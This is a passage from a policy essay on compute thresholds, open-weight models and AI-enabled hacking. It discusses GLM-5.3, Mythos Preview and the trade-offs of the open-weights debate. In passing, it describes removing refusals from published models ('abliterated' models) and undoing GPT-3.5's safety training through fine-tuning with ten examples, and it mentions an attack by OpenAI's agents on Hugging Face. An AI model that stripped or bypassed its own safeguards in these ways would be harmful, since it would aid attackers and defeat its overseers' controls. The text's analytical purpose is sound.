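| 10^22 to 10^23 | approval and monitoring | up to ten weeks | a million reinforcement learning attempts (3.2 × 10^22) |
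| above 10^23, on an existing model | banned | more than ten weeks | ten million such attempts (3.2 × 10^23) |
| above 10^24, including pretraining | banned | more than two years | pretraining GLM-5 (about 6.7 × 10^24) |

If this agreement had been in force earlier, it would have banned GLM-5's pretraining and might have banned the post-training that produced GLM-5.3, depending on how much compute Zhipu used. But Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, so they aim only to prevent large modifications to them.

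Removing a published model's refusals would therefore need no approval. Running the modified model would not need approval either, since a server with eight H200s has half the permitted computing speed and 1,128 GB of memory, below the limit of 1,280 GB. The server's memory is enough for GLM-5.3 at 8 bits per weight.

The ban on larger modifications would also be hard to enforce on unmonitored chips, because sixteen H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. The memory limit would help, because GLM-5.3's weights alone take 1,506 GB at 16 bits. Full training wouldn't fit, although light fine-tuning of a compressed copy might. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to spread over separate sites than pretraining, and that even pretraining could be spread over several clusters below the limit.

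These gaps matter less for the proposal's purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence rather than to stop criminals from using existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once running a model is enough to cause catastrophic harm, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. They wanted a halt before anyone trained such a model.

The costs would be high even so:

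- **Privacy.** For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show the coalition's staff all its code and training data. Inspectors could also interview researchers, to check that nobody was working on banned methods.
- **Inspection.** Countries would have 120 days to find and register every group of chips above the limit. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult. By that guide, a cluster just large enough to pretrain GLM-5 in 90 days is already a doubtful case. They expect inspectors to need continuous access to the chips until remote monitoring matures, which might take two to five years.
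- **Ordinary use.** A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 5,600 H100 GPU-hours at the 50% utilisation assumed elsewhere, or $11,000 at $2 an hour. A company that wanted to spend more than that on fine-tuning would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Where inspectors couldn't verify what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The proposal allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

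Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement could leak sensitive information and give governments powers they might abuse. They consider these risks smaller than the danger of letting a private company build superintelligence.

They also say the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. The memory limit would then be 640 GB, so the server with eight H200s would need monitoring. Four H200s, which have enough memory (564 GB) for the 4-bit version of GLM-5.3, would still be exempt. A limit low enough to cover every useful model would eventually include gaming cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

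## What does governing large training clusters still achieve?

Governing large training runs still shows governments where new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first, and it can slow rival powers that want their own leading models. It does almost nothing to stop individuals or criminal groups from using already published models.

### Is training compute a good guide to danger?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the thresholds governments have chosen are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then led a research group at the AI company Cohere, thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon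 with 180 billion, and Cohere's Aya 23 beat BLOOM, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

Her examples are weaker than they look because they compare models by parameter count, not training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can take more compute than a larger one trained on little. The models that performed worse were also older. The comparisons mostly show that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time, which nobody in this debate denies.

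Heim and Koessler accept much of her criticism. On their account, training compute predicts a model's error, the error predicts its abilities, and the abilities predict the risk, but each link is loose. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk would then be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Supporters of compute thresholds still prefer compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's code or data. Testing the model gives better evidence but comes later. Regulators should therefore use the threshold only to choose which models to examine, and use the examination to decide which safeguards a model needs. The EU already does this with websites, using a threshold of 45 million monthly users to select the platforms that must assess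 their risks.

The harder disagreement is over models that the filter misses. GLM-5's pretraining fell below the EU's threshold, yet GLM-5.3, which Zhipu built by further training on what appears to be much the same base, came close to Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's hacking tests. That is a point for Hooker. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because measuring again after every fine-tuning run would be a burden, and allowing for later improvements when choosing the number. They cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a threshold meant to catch any model that could end up as capable as a 10^25 one would have to be

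10^25 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^23 FLOP

This rule would easily have covered GLM-5. But a run of that size costs only about $560,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so the rule would also cover many small companies.

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released that year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. If developers released 200 models in a year and the rule covered the top 5%, it would cover ten of them, however much compute they had used, and regulators could keep up with that number. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether its model would be among the ten, and the eleventh might be dangerous too.

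Fixed thresholds create a workload problem for regulators as more models cross them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, about fifteen times GLM-5's pretraining compute. Falling training costs are a reason to lower it instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can without a full parliamentary vote. It rejects capability tests as the main trigger because testers can't check for dangers that nobody has thought of.

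*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a more modest defence of compute thresholds. Registering a model with the government is a small burden for a developer, so a crude trigger is good enough for that duty, and it may be the only workable one until governments can test models well. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but it doesn't help with the dangerous models they miss.

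### How control of the largest runs could buy time

Pilz and colleagues argue that the biggest spenders reach dangerous abilities first. If so, there is a reason to govern them even though others eventually catch up. The price of catching up can fall quickly. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

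Pilz and colleagues call the time between first discovery and wide spread a critical period. During it, the developer can use the model to find weaknesses in other people's systems before attackers have anything comparable. For hacking, a computer is safe from a newly discovered flaw only if

time to find the flaw + time to write a fix + time to install it < time until attackers have the ability

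Controls on large runs are meant to lengthen the right-hand side, while distillation, further training and publishing weights shorten it. Pilz and colleagues say only that oversight of the largest developers would help "at least for a time". Sastry and colleagues support compute governance but expect progress in hardware and software to weaken many of its mechanisms.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

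The period from April to August 2026 is a good test of this argument. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't put it on general sale. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. Defenders therefore had about 20 weeks before anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

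They used the time productively. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is a count of flaws found, however, and a flaw stays dangerous until the people who run the software install a fix. Suppose a company released a fix 90 days after Anthropic's announcement, and half of the remaining unprotected users installed it every 30 days. The share still exposed would be

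2^(−days since the fix ÷ 30)

or 41% when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and 29% when it released the weights two weeks later. The 30 days are an assumption, but the example shows why even a short delay is worth having and why a few months may not be enough.

There is also direct evidence that defenders hadn't finished. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers, working with GLM-5.3, found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices, as well as the ones in a browser. In another test, they gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model combined the two into an attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention. Disclosing a flaw therefore helps attackers against everyone who hasn't yet installed the fix. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched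 flaws would probably increase over the following months.

The 20 weeks were useful but not sufficient. They probably helped large software makers and the organisations Anthropic selected most, and hospitals and small firms running old equipment least. Some of the benefit may not have depended on Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same flaws by other means, and that Aisle, a security company that sells its own AI product, claims to outperform Mythos in several tests.

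It is hard to say how much of the interval was due to chip governance. Anthropic limited the release voluntarily. American export controls may have slowed Zhipu, but the post-training that separated GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 took only about two months, and no threshold prevented it. The high price of frontier training did help, because few companies could build such a model in April and a handful of decisions kept it out of general circulation. If twenty developers had reached that level at once, one of them would probably have published its model.

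### What stands in the way of different attackers?

The ratings below are rough judgements based on current models' costs and test results. They assume the attacker wants to use an AI model to hack or to help make a biological or chemical weapon.

| Actor | Pretraining compute | Weights | Run-time compute | Skill | Materials outside computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | not needed | free to download | enough for a few tasks | a major obstacle | a major obstacle for weapons, minor for hacking |
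| Criminal group | not needed | free to download | limits the number of agents | partly available for hire | minor for hacking |
| Mid-sized state | an obstacle to building its own frontier model | free to download | limits large operations | varies | obtainable with effort |
| Rival power | the main obstacle to taking the lead | publishes its own, may steal others | the main limit on large-scale use | available | obtainable |

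A lone individual can download a model whose refusals someone else has already removed. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a common label for such models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported after GLM-5.2's release that the barrier for would-be hackers was falling. But skilled researchers supervised the $20 Chrome attack, and a beginner would struggle to replace 20 minutes of an expert's attention. For a biological weapon, the person would also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governing large clusters affects this person mainly by delaying the next model they can download.

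Criminal groups already have much of the hacking skill they need and can buy more. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes an economy of people who sell access to hacked networks, payment services and ready-made attack tools. He argues that no single task holds most of these groups back, so they would gain from agents that help with many tasks at once, managed by a few people. Renting the chips to run four hundred agents with slow replies costs about $2,100 a day. The cloud company that rents out those chips is better placed to notice such a group than a regulator who looks for training clusters.

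*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offer GPUs. Another estimate gives the United States about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. A mid-sized state probably can't train a leading model, but it doesn't need to if it can use published weights. How much it can do with them depends on how many copies it can run and how many capable people it employs. Controls on pretraining keep such a state dependent on models trained elsewhere, but they don't prevent it from having dangerous ones.

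For a rival power, pretraining compute matters most. In June 2026, Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the chips and data for a competitive frontier model. GLM-5.3, which appeared two months later, has made that claim look too strong, at least for hacking. But the best open-weight models still trail by about four to seven months on hacking tests, and a state that wanted to run tens of thousands of agents would need tens of thousands of H200s or equivalent chips. Chip controls affect both the size of that lag and the number of agents a state can run.

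Smuggling weakens export controls. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, enough to pretrain GLM-5 in about a month. But that is far too few for a country to match the American companies' total computing power, so smuggling weakens the controls less as training runs get larger.

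### The argument over open weights

Governments could restrict the publication of model weights if that is how individuals and criminals get their models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks". According to the report, they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and that open models let more people find and repair flaws.

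Their best example is Hugging Face, which turned to open-weight models that month because the safeguards on closed models blocked its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents. A company responding to a break-in can't easily wait for someone else to approve its requests.

The reply is that Hugging Face needed a capable model that would carry out its requests, which doesn't require everyone to have one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at building attacks. A defender that had registered in advance might have got help from one of these models without any weights being public. Registration works less well for small organisations that don't expect to be attacked, and for foreign ones that may lose access for political reasons.

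Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite was at least as likely. The positions match the companies' businesses. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Google and Microsoft rent out chips. Thinking Machines, which publishes weights itself, warns that without strong open models a few laboratories would hold most of the expertise, and nobody outside could examine or correct the assumptions built into their models. But it also says that the overall effect of open weights on security is uncertain, and that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe.

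Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the strongest case against restricting open models. He argues that if governments block them without offering an alternative, people will turn to informal copies, smuggled chips and providers in other countries, where nobody can audit them, and poorer countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies. He points out that customers can also undo the safety training of closed models when the owners allow fine-tuning. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own service, using ten examples and less than $0.20.

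That last comparison is imperfect, because a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples, refuse them or shut the service down, but nobody can do this once someone has downloaded the model. Gomes would rather leave the weights open and have chips record and limit unapproved training, but no chip yet does this in a way regulators could rely on, and the chips already sold never will.

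His argument about displacement is better, at least against a ban by one country. The Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot publish the strongest open-weight models, and an American ban wouldn't bind them. It would stop American companies from offering alternatives while attackers kept downloading the Chinese models. Restrictions on the next, more capable release make more sense if the leading developers in both countries accept them, since every release permanently raises what anyone can do.

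### Other places to intervene

Release decisions are the most effective point for addressing threats that cluster controls miss, because they come after training and before the first download. Zhipu temporarily held back GLM-5.3, and according to Axios, only selected security partners could use it during that time, in controlled environments. A fixed two-week delay is not tied to how long defenders need. Thinking Machines suggests asking whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress. For GLM-5.3, that might have meant waiting to publish until most users of the affected software had installed the fixes. Such voluntary rules last only as long as competitors follow them.

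Companies that host models can check customers, watch for misuse and close accounts. These measures are most useful against people who need a lot of compute to run a model. The companies can do little about someone running a model on a machine at home. Small groups mostly rent their chips, so stricter checks on renters would probably inconvenience criminal groups more than a lower training threshold would.

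Governments can also restrict access to closed models, but customers may then switch to open ones. In June 2026, Washington blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that this raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and gave Chinese developers a chance to expand abroad. Banning selected dangerous uses would be less likely to drive customers away than banning whole countries.

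The remaining option is defence. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and advises governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private computer systems. This is mostly right for hacking. Better patching protects against every attacker in the table, whichever model they use, and Ord's worry about people who spend heavily on a few results matters less when fewer weaknesses are left to find. But delay matters more than this advice suggests, since a hospital that needs six months to replace old equipment is safer if the next model arrives in seven months rather than four.

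The advice is much weaker for biology. Software makers can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even when defenders have better models, and they want governments to act early against the spread of dangerous biological abilities. To do that, governments need to know about a dangerous model before its weights are public, and the developers with the largest clusters are still the most likely to have one first.
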